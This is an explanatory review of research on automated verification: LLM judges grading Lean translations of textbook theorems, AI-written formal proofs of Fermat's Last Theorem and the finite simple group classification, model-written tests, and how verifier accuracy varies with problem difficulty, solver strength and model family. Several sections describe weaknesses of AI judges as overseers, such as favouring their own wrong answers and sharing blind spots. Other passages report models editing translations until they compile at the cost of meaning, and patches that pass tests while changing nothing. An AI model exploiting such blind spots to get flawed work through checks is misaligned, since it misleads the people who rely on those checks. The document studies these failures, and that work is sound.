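*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models faithfully translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The textbooks contain no Lean versions, and a statement can have several faithful translations, so there was no reference answer to compare with. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each translation that compiled a grade from 0 to 10, and the researchers accepted those that got at least 9 from both. For the two newest models, only GPT-5.2 graded the translations.

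| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 29% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

The most useful tool for GPT-5.2 was access to Lean's error messages. With this tool alone, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number accepted rose only from 45 to 127. The accepted share of compiling translations fell from 83% to 63%. A model that keeps editing a translation until it compiles can remove part of the original meaning.

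Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human reviewers. On a random sample of 59 statements translated by another system, the judges agreed with the majority of three reviewers 54 times. The judges rarely accepted a bad translation but rejected some good ones. They rejected 67 compiling translations from GPT-5.2 with tools, 13 of which the human majority considered faithful. Corrected for both kinds of error, that system's rate of faithful translation was about 61%.

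People also find it difficult to judge whether a formal translation matches the original statement. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean translation without containing the identity. Two reviewers gave this translation 5 and 2 out of 10, but the third gave it 10.

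For the newest models, most rejections seem to be the judge's mistakes. Two AI reviewers, one with access to Lean, examined the 54 rejected translations from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They found translation errors in four, blamed the judge alone for 32, and blamed a defective textbook statement, at least in part, for the other 18. Counting the 32 as faithful raises the two models' combined rate from 83% to about 90%. This figure is rough because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers and nobody examined the accepted translations. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

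A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations that compile are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are justified. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of its rejections are justified.

Lean can settle some of these disagreements. If people trust one formal version of a statement, a model can try to prove that another version is equivalent. Zhang and colleagues found such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations, and the other 70 pairs may also be equivalent. Lean also proved that the two translations were equivalent in nine pairs where GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

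Textbook statements mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines, while newer mathematics often needs new definitions, and those definitions can be wrong too. Buzzard writes on Xena that one Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier tests of judges that check whether translations are faithful used easier mathematics and left out definitions. It therefore includes 200 translated statements and definitions from graduate-level mathematics, each labelled as faithful to the original or not.

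Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's headline result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it published in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper that proves a conjecture open since 1960, the main theorem in the Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code's main theorem matched the paper's, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

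### Two very long proofs

Two projects in 2026 show how much checking a kernel can take over. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of that theorem in August. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups.

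| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Published human proof | 129 pages, plus the earlier results it uses | About 15,000 pages |
| Time to formalize | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| New definitions needed to read the statement | None | About 5,600 lines |

The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem produced about six billion tokens of output and divided the work into 29,511 theorems. They could prove each theorem separately, using only the statements of the theorems it depended on, so an agent could build on a theorem that nobody had proved yet. A false theorem could not have entered the finished proof, but agents could have wasted days on it, so they usually reviewed each other's statements first. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a false lemma that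 passed one review on the last day. The first reviewer had argued that a particular case worked, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample.

Afterwards, the team combined all the pieces into a single project and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A comparison tool checked that the final theorem exactly matched the one in a reference file built on Mathlib alone, and nanoda checked the whole proof again. Mistakes in the agents' own definitions couldn't have weakened the final theorem, because its statement doesn't use those definitions.

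Mechanical checking at this scale still takes computing power and maintenance. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof himself, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a larger machine. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. One update to Lean and Mathlib led to changes in 26% of the proof files.

Formalizing the classification also tested the published proof. Axiom found mostly minor problems, such as typing errors and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published arguments, about one for every 440 pages, were significant enough to list separately. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the 1986 proof depends, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, and proved the theorem another way.

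A critic can miss an error like this because a plausible assertion gives no reason to look closer. Lean requires a proof of every assertion, so the agents were bound to find the error when they tried to prove this one. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 715 papers and books, more than any one referee could check at this level of detail.

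But the formal statement of the classification is harder to trust than Fermat's. Its 5,600 lines of definitions include those of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. In November, Buzzard wrote that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. If an error in a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But if the error made a definition too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

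### Inputs and expected outputs

Developers check software with tests more often than with proofs. A typical test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. Models can write both the input and the expected output, but the two aren't equally hard to write.

Suppose a program has to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Any table of distances is a valid test input, but to write the expected output, the model has to solve the same problem as the program. With four towns, the model can compare all three trips, but tests that small miss bugs that appear only with larger inputs.

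*Judging Is Not Enumerating* measures this difference using programming problems with reliable reference tests. Models judged finished programs fairly well, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The suites often tested for requirements that weren't in the problem. When the researchers replaced the wrong expected outputs with the results of a correct program, the repaired suites caught at least 94% of wrong programs, which shows that the models had chosen good inputs.

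Those models wrote the tests without reasoning first. Reasoning narrowed a Claude Opus model's gap between judging programs and writing tests, but it didn't help GPT-5.1.

Other research also finds many faulty tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which 34% to 62% of model-written tests were often found to be invalid. With newer models, *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) finds that a little over half of the generated tests pass and only about 40% to 50% are usable.

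A simple filter discards any test suite that rejects a program known to be correct. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, this reduced the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but kept only 5% to 39% of the suites. It also favoured suites that tested nothing, which made up 43% of those kept from the weakest model. Correcting the expected outputs first left 3 to 11 times as many usable suites and removed the empty ones. But both methods need a correct program, which isn't available for a new task.

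A developer who has no correct program to check tests against can run them on other attempts at the task. *CASCADE* (2026) uses this approach to find code that doesn't match its documentation. A model writes tests from the documentation, and if one fails on the existing code, the model writes new code from the same documentation. If the test passes on the new code, the existing code is probably wrong. If it fails on both, the test may be wrong.

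In the paper's example, a function should return true if a text starts with *any* word on a list. The model misreads this as *all* the words and writes a test that expects false where the answer is true. The test fails on both the old code and the model's new code, so the tool ignores it. But if the model repeats its misreading in the new code, the test passes there, and the tool wrongly reports a bug in the old code.

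A test can also check a property of the output instead of an exact value. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, the output must be in the list, and no number in the list may be greater. If a model writes only the second condition, the test will accept 100 as the maximum of −5, −2 and −10. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model's condition rejects the correct answer, −2. *VeriContest* (2026) finds weak conditions by breaking a correct program and checking whether the condition rejects the program's wrong outputs.

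### How wrong programs escape

More tests catch more wrong programs, but only if the tests fail in different places. Suppose each test catches 30% of wrong programs. If tests work independently, a wrong program passes *k* of them with probability 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>. Now suppose instead that 10% of wrong programs contain an error that none of the tests looks for. To keep the same 30% average, each test must catch a third of the others, so the share that escapes is

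$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

Expected outputs can also be wrong. The last column of the table gives the chance that a *correct* program passes if each expected output has an independent 5% chance of being wrong.

| Tests | Wrong programs that pass, independent tests | Wrong programs that pass, shared blind spot | Correct programs that pass, 5% of expected outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
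| 1 | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 22% | 77% |
| 10 | 3% | 12% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 36% |

After ten tests, adding more of the same kind catches few of the incorrect programs that the first ten missed, but it keeps rejecting more correct ones. A different kind of test would help more than another ten of these.

Tests are likely to miss errors when the same model writes both the program and the tests, or when it writes the tests after reading the program. If it thinks a discount applies to orders over $100 when the customer said $100 or more, both the code and the expected output for a $100 order will be wrong, and the test will pass. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied a related case, in which models wrote formal specifications for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of these programs received a valid specification that matched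 the original requirement. Far more of the specifications failed verification than wrongly accepted the faulty program. When a specification did accept it, this was more often because the faulty code had misled the model than because the specification was too weak.

Tests written by people can also miss errors. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers had models reproduce changes that people had made to open-source projects, then inspected 212 of them by hand. The patches from GPT-4o, an older model, passed 124 of the projects' test suites, but the inspection found that some passing patches were incorrect. Some of the incorrect patches changed nothing, which a test suite can't detect if the unchanged code already passes it.

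The best current models write checking programs that reject valid solutions more often than they accept invalid ones. In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues found that GPT-6-astra's programs rejected about a third of valid solutions but accepted only about 5% of invalid ones.

### When conversion saves work

When a task is converted into machine-checkable form, the difficult judgment is whether the specification is right, not whether the answer is. This saves work when the specification is much shorter than the answer or when many answers can be checked against the same specification. Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, since a reader can check a one-line statement instead of 13 million lines of proof. The classification has 5,600 lines of definitions, about one for every 7,700 lines of Lean code. Reading them carefully would be a substantial job for an expert, but a far smaller one than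 refereeing 15,000 pages.

For everyday software, the calculation is closer. Suppose a payroll program needs 40 tests, and an accountant takes ten minutes to work out each expected output, or 400 minutes in total. If a reviewer can check the program in two hours, testing a single version takes more than three times as long as reviewing it. Because the tests can be reused, they save time overall from the fourth version onwards, provided they are as reliable as the reviewer.

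Converting a task into machine-checkable form saves little work when the specification is as complicated as the answer, as in Wentworth's example of a large piece of C code. It can also be worse than reviewing the answer directly if a model writes the specification and nobody reads it, because the result of the machine check then looks more certain than it is.

A working program is often the easiest specification to obtain. A company rewriting an old payroll system in a faster language can run both versions on the same thousand employees' records and use the old version's outputs as the expected results. People only have to examine the cases where the two disagree, but a mistake copied from the old system won't fail any test.

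## Problem difficulty and who made the errors

Suppose a company compares two tasks before deciding where to use an AI verifier. On logic puzzles, the solver is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The verifier gain is 25 points. On payroll calculations, the verifier has the same two rates, but the solver is right 90% of the time and the gain is only six points. The verifier judges both tasks equally well, and the gain is smaller on payroll because the solver leaves fewer mistakes to remove. If the company compared only the gains, it might wrongly conclude that puzzles are easier to check because they have short certificates.

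Zhou and colleagues found that the true positive rate depends mostly on how hard the problems are, while the true negative rate depends mostly on how strong the solver is. A task feature can therefore seem to make checking easier when the actual cause is easier problems or a weaker solver.

### Easier problems and correct answers

Zhou and colleagues used 12 benchmarks containing 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, each attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 models. Each model then judged answers from all 15, including its own. For each problem and solver, it judged eight of the 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The models reasoned in writing when judging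 and had no reference answers.

In all three subject areas, verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty, except that two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length also rejected more wrong answers on easier problems.

The main pattern probably arises because verifiers often solve the problem again and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five balls, all different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the same colour, and the bags end up the same if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. When GPT-4o checked a correct solution from a much smaller model, it calculated 1/5 itself and rejected the solution.

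To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's written checks. On hard problems, the verifier's own reasoning contained a solving mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected an answer, and this share grew with difficulty. The figure may overstate how often the verifier solved the problem again, because GPT-4.1-mini was told to count almost any statement about what is correct as a solution, and any contradiction of the reference answer as a mistake. A verifier that rejects a correct answer is likely to contradict the reference somewhere.

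Multiple-choice questions give a clearer sign. Suppose a verifier accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If it solves a question with *k* options with probability *q*, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, then

$$\text{TPR} = q, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{1-q}{k-1}$$

This verifier does worse than a coin flip whenever *q* is below 1/*k*. With three options and a 20% chance of solving the question, it accepts 20% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 40%. With ten options and the same chance of solving the question, it accepts only 9% of wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy is 56%. Zhou and colleagues did find balanced accuracies below 50% on hard reasoning problems, which include questions with three options. They found none in mathematics, where answers are open-ended, or on the knowledge questions, which have up to ten options.

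As problems get harder, *q* falls, and by the formula the verifier then rejects more correct answers. It still rejects most wrong answers when many answers are possible, so difficulty affects that rate less.

### Stronger solvers make less visible mistakes

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. In all three subject areas, nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the solver was stronger. The share of correct answers they accepted rose only slightly as solvers got stronger.

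Differences in difficulty don't explain the decline, because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer from each solver and repeated the draw eight times.

Weak solvers tend to make mistakes that are easy to see. When asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes from the first six have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then counted that case as even and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, Zhou and colleagues found that contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing final answers became less common as solvers improved. A strong solver is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there.

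Two other causes may contribute. Problems with wrong reference answers easily pass the filter because every solver seems to fail them, and they lower the measured rejection rate most for strong solvers. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B also come from the same developer and may share blind spots.

### One task, two solvers

The table applies Qwen2.5-72B's two rejection rates to a weak solver that is right half the time and a strong one that is right 90% of the time. It assumes the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from both. The middle row shows what would happen if the strong solver's mistakes were as easy to detect as the weak solver's. The last column divides the gain by the largest possible gain.

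| Solver | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 32% | 74% | 24 points | 48% |
| Strong, with the weak solver's kind of mistakes | 90% | 32% | 96% | 6 points | 62% |
| Strong | 90% | 83% | 91% | 1 point | 7% |

The task and the verifier are the same in every row, but the gain almost disappears with the strong solver. Most of the drop, from 24 points to six, happens because the strong solver has fewer mistakes to remove, and the rest because those mistakes are harder to detect. Dividing the gain by the possible gain corrects only for the first cause.

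Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with real solvers on 181 mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Filtering helped fairly weak solvers the most and the strongest only a little. For strong solvers, using GPT-4o as the verifier added little more than using the weaker Qwen2.5-7B.

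Song and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, when they paired solvers and verifiers of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the other model held fixed, the generation-verification gap grew with the verifier's training compute and shrank with the solver's. Small verifiers did not always improve the answers of larger solvers. Song and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to stronger solvers' errors being harder to detect, but the gap would also shrink if stronger solvers just made fewer errors. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest Qwen-2 model was right 26% of the time and the largest 82%, so a verifier could raise the largest model's accuracy by at most 18 points. Zhou and colleagues' rejection rates are better evidence that stronger solvers' errors are harder to detect, because they don't depend on how many mistakes a solver makes.

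### Whether good solvers are good verifiers

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems also judged answers better, and the relation was close to a straight line. Within narrow bands of difficulty, it often wasn't:

- On problems that models solved 40% to 50% of the time, judging improved steadily with solving.
- On problems with success rates of 10% to 30%, better solvers were barely better judges. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%.
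- On problems with success rates of 80% to 90%, judging improved steadily until a model solved about 90% of them. Beyond that, small differences in solving went with large differences in judging.

On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies at checking solutions differed by about ten points. Being able to solve a problem evidently isn't enough to find a subtle flaw in someone else's solution. If researchers compare a benchmark of mostly medium problems with one of mostly hard problems, solving skill will appear to matter for checking on the first but not on the second, whatever the tasks are.

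The models in that study are now old. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly updates the results by testing newer models on writing university-level proofs and on judging 888 model-written proofs that mathematicians had graded. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how much a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Odds multiplied by |
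|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 1.6 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that stronger provers are generally better at rejecting invalid proofs, though they may also reject valid ones over minor faults. Claude Opus 4.8 is a clear exception. It proved almost three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at filtering proofs, because it accepted most invalid ones.

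All the models judged the same proofs, so the comparison between them is fair. But these rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier model gave inconsistent verdicts. The published rates also combine proofs from different solvers, so they can't show whether frontier models' mistakes are the hardest to detect.

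### Checking a similar model's work

A solver's mistakes can also be harder for one verifier to catch than for another. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Gains from verification were largest when the solver and verifier came from different families.

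Lu and colleagues looked for a reason by measuring how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. They compared 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. The verifier accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. The gain fell as similarity rose for pairs from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

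After being trained to reason, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became more useful as checkers for other model families.

Solver strength may explain part of this result. A strong model checking itself has to detect a strong solver's mistakes, while its results on other families are averaged over solvers that include much weaker ones, whose mistakes are easier to detect. A strong verifier would therefore show a larger gain across families even if it had no particular difficulty detecting its own errors.

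In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations for six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged the same wrong answers from all six, with the same prompt and without being told which model had written them. A statistical model then adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient and some solvers' errors being more convincing. After this adjustment, each verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a verifier that accepted half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

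This could happen even if models don't recognise and prefer their own work, because a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. Solving the question again helps little with the model's own errors. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model answer again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Comparing verdicts only on questions that both models had got wrong would show whether models still favour their own answers.

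*PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, includes newer commercial models. It reports that GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models were each worst at judging their own answers. Using a different model, GPT-5.4, as the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82. But GPT-5.4 was also by far the best at judging itself, so some of the improvement comes from using a better verifier.

Choosing a verifier from another company may help less when both models are frontier models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors correlate when they pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, but only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that accurate models made more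 similar errors, as did models from the same developer. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, which used models to check product data, the correlation was higher within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34). A difference in family is therefore only a rough guide to whether two models make different mistakes, but researchers can measure the overlap directly.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

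To find out whether a task feature makes checking easier, researchers need tasks that differ in that feature and in little else. Several things should stay the same:

- **The difficulty of the problems**, measured by how often the same set of models solves them.
- **The solver's strength**, because a strong solver makes fewer mistakes and hides them better. Reporting both rates separately shows which of these effects is at work.
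- **The relation between solver and verifier.** A test in which models check themselves on one task and each other on another can't isolate the feature.
- **The source of the wrong answers.** In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can detect fake citations, two models caught 72% to 73% of the fakes written by a language model, but 87% to 94% of those made by altering real citations. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that only the solver's own errors reveal the blind spots it shares with a verifier.
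- **The answer format**, including the number of options, since a verifier that solves again is more likely to repeat the solver's mistake when there are few.
- **The verifier's instructions and reasoning budget.** In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, one strict prompt brought the acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most models, possibly because they rejected most proofs without finding the real errors.
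- **The quality of the reference answers**, since faulty ones distort the measured rates.

Matching tasks on difficulty may remove part of the effect under study, because a model that solves puzzles by guessing and checking will find those with short certificates easier.

A better design changes the feature but keeps the problems the same. Sarrof and colleagues did this when they rewrote Lights Out plans to state which lights were on. To test whether visible working helps a verifier, researchers could show it each of one solver's answers to 500 mathematics problems twice, in separate conversations, once with the full working and once with only the final result. The problems, the solver and the mistakes would be identical, so any consistent difference in the verdicts would come from the working.

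## Patterns by domain in critique benchmarks and multi-task comparisons

Comparisons across many kinds of task control for few of these factors, but they are still the main evidence on how the verification advantage varies between domains. One of the broadest is by Lu and colleagues.

### Nine datasets in two groups

Lu and colleagues' results by task seem to come from the 21 of their 37 models that had further training after pretraining. Verifier gains were larger on four of their nine datasets than on the other five, whether models checked their own answers, answers from related models or answers from other model families.

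- **Larger gains:** GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics), 3-SAT and Sudoku.
- **Smaller gains:** CSQA (commonsense questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), the science and social-science parts of MMLU, and matrix multiplication.

Lu and colleagues attribute the puzzle result to the puzzles' short certificates. For the knowledge tests, they give the same reason as Song and colleagues, that checking an answer takes the knowledge needed to give it.

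Their puzzles were too small for certificates to matter much. The 3-SAT formulas had at most eight variables and eight clauses. A clause with three different variables is false for only one assignment in eight, so a random guess satisfies all eight clauses about 34% of the time. Each Sudoku had 12 blanks in a grid of 81 cells, and in the published example several rows have only one blank. A solver can fill those blanks by finding the missing digit, while a full check covers 27 rows, columns and boxes, so solving such a puzzle may take no more work than checking it.

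The explanation for matrices is more plausible at the 4-by-4 size tested. Recomputing the product takes 64 multiplications, while one trial of Freivalds' check takes 48 and can miss an error.

The answer format may explain part of the difference between mathematics and knowledge. CSQA, GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, while all four datasets with larger gains have open answers. Suppose that a solver and a verifier each get 60% of questions right, independently, and that the verifier accepts an answer only if it matches its own. With four options and random mistakes, the verifier accepts 13% of wrong answers, and the gain is 27 points. If the answers are open and two wrong answers match only 1% of the time, the gain is 40 points, even if the questions require the same knowledge.

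Format can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions without answer options. But their models were older and gave one-word verdicts, so their result doesn't show how much of the difference here comes from knowledge.

When models checked other models' work, gains were larger on datasets that models solved more often, but there was essentially no such relation when they checked their own. AIME didn't fit the pattern, and Lu and colleagues suggest that some models had seen similar problems in training. This is plausible because the AIME problems go back to 1983.

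The nine datasets contain about 8,500 problems, so the estimate for each dataset is fairly precise, but a claim about task features still rests on nine cases. Correctly predicting the top four datasets would have been impressive, because there are 126 ways to choose four from nine. Lu and colleagues instead looked for a common feature after seeing that the results formed two groups. The feature they proposed, mathematical and logical reasoning, needs an exception for matrix multiplication. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that these models filtered answers to mathematics problems and small puzzles better than answers to multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

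### Earlier critique benchmarks

Work from 2022 and 2024 compared domains using models that are now very old. Its scores are outdated, but its measurement problems are still common.

Saunders and colleagues compared choosing between answers by a model's own judgment with choosing by its critiques. Judgment worked better on summaries and 3-SAT, so the models detected flaws there that they didn't put into words. Critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries did not clearly shrink as models got larger.

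Because a program discarded invalid critiques, lucky guesses may partly explain the result for reading comprehension. In the published example, an answer covers two questions with four options each, and a critique names one wrong choice and gives the right one. There are six possible critiques, so if only one choice is wrong, a blind guess corrects it one time in six. In the addition task, a critique has to name a digit and its correct value. A guess would succeed about one time in 60, too rarely for luck to explain much.

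The synthetic tasks were also chosen partly because critiques of the answers were easier to check than the answers themselves, so the results can't show how often tasks have this property. When writers hid a flaw in a summary, labellers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques from the model.

In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) compared how well 17 models solve problems, judge answers and correct them on 15 datasets. The datasets covered mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, code and "algorithmic" tasks (counting objects and repeating words as instructed). Models scored higher at judging than at solving in mathematics and code, but lower in the algorithmic tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that models judge logic better than detail. Another explanation is that checking a count requires counting again.

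But the two scores are on different scales, because solving is measured by accuracy and judging by an F1 score for spotting wrong answers. About 52% of the answers in the benchmark were wrong, so a verifier that called every answer wrong would get an F1 score of 68%. When models saw worked examples first, only GPT-4 beat that, with 86%. GPT-3.5 scored 60%, and the average was 51%.

This baseline also rises with the share of wrong answers. Calling everything wrong scores 82% if 70% of the answers are wrong, but 46% if 30% are. A domain with more wrong answers can therefore seem easier to judge. This problem doesn't affect the finding that some models got a question right and then misjudged someone else's answer to it, since that finding compares results question by question.

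*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on several kinds of critique across nine tasks. Five of the tasks involve ordinary language (translation, chat, question answering, summaries and harmlessness) and four involve mathematics or code. The table gives averages over all the models.

| | Language tasks | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of written critiques, out of 10 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
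| Correlation with human scores when scoring answers | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Correct choice between two answers, in both orders | 27% | 11% |
| Correlation with human scores when scoring critiques | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Critiques of mathematics and code were harder to write but easier to judge, although a correlation of 0.23 is still weak. In the third row, a model had to choose the right answer twice, once with the answers in each order, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The average model did worse than that on mathematics and code, probably because many models favoured the answer in a particular position.

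The judges of critiques also saw a reference critique that people had corrected. In a separate test, removing the reference lowered GPT-4-turbo's correlation with human scores from 0.66 to 0.47. A reference probably helps most when a critique is plainly right or wrong. If the reference says that line four has a sign error, the judge only has to check whether the critique being judged mentions it.

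Models' own critiques did not help them correct mathematics or code. The models corrected 13.0% of faulty answers using their own critiques, 14.4% with no critique, and 43.7% with critiques that people had checked. On the language tasks, their own critiques helped slightly.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks cover longer and more practical work. Their scores use different measures, so the rows in this table aren't comparable with each other.

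| What the models judge | Measure | Best model overall | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a research report meets a requirement | Balanced accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.7% | Llama-3.1-8B: 51.6% |
| Whether a coding agent's work meets a requirement | Balanced accuracy | GPT-5.4: 89.4% | Llama-3.1-8B: 61.7% |
| Which of 32 attempts at a terminal task succeeded | Share of possible improvement, two benchmarks | GLM-5.2: 53% and 65% | Small models: 28–31% and 41–45% |
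| Which of two formal proofs is right | Pairwise accuracy, five types of error | Claude Opus 4.5: 46–72% | GPT-5.2: 26–46% |

The first two rows come from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which had 18 models decide whether a piece of work met a single rubric requirement. Two groups of people labelled all 2,458 cases separately and then settled their disagreements. Measured against these final labels, the people averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best models were about as reliable as a person.

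In one case the judge got wrong, a user asked an assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refused, citing a rule it had been told to keep hidden. The judge was checking whether the answer avoided revealing hidden instructions. It passed the answer because the refusal was right, but missed that the explanation revealed the rule.

Models did worse on coding, but the code itself may have little to do with it. The records of the coding agents' work averaged 49,400 tokens, seven times as long as the reports, and a requirement about tool use may make the judge inspect every call in the record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% on requirements about planning but 72% on those about tools. The high scores apply only to clear requirements, because Peng and colleagues removed those that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information.

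*FrontierFinance*, which used a less controlled rubric, reports that a model grading long financial tasks consistently overrated other models' work, even though the rubric was detailed.

Only the terminal-task results in the table compare judging with the quality of the solver's answers. *Blind Spots* (2026) took 32 attempts at each task from one small model and had other models pick the attempt most likely to have passed. The score is the share of the possible improvement over random picking, so random picking scores 0% and perfect picking scores 100%. Every verifier in the table did better than random. When the attempts came from two other solvers, one of them GLM-5.2 itself, the small models scored 22–47% as verifiers and GLM-5.2 scored 52–74%.

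A proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is correct, so formal proofs are a useful test of whether a language model can carry out a check that is easy for a program. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46% and GPT-5.2 scored 26% when the error was a small change to the proof. Several judge models scored over 90% when the error was Python code inserted into the proof, but many of them scored 10% or less on wrong proofs padded with extra text.

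Some models built for formal proving scored close to zero throughout. Random guessing would normally get half of such pairs right, so near-zero scores suggest that the scoring rule was stricter or that the models failed to give a usable verdict. These scores don't show that writing proofs makes a model bad at judging them.

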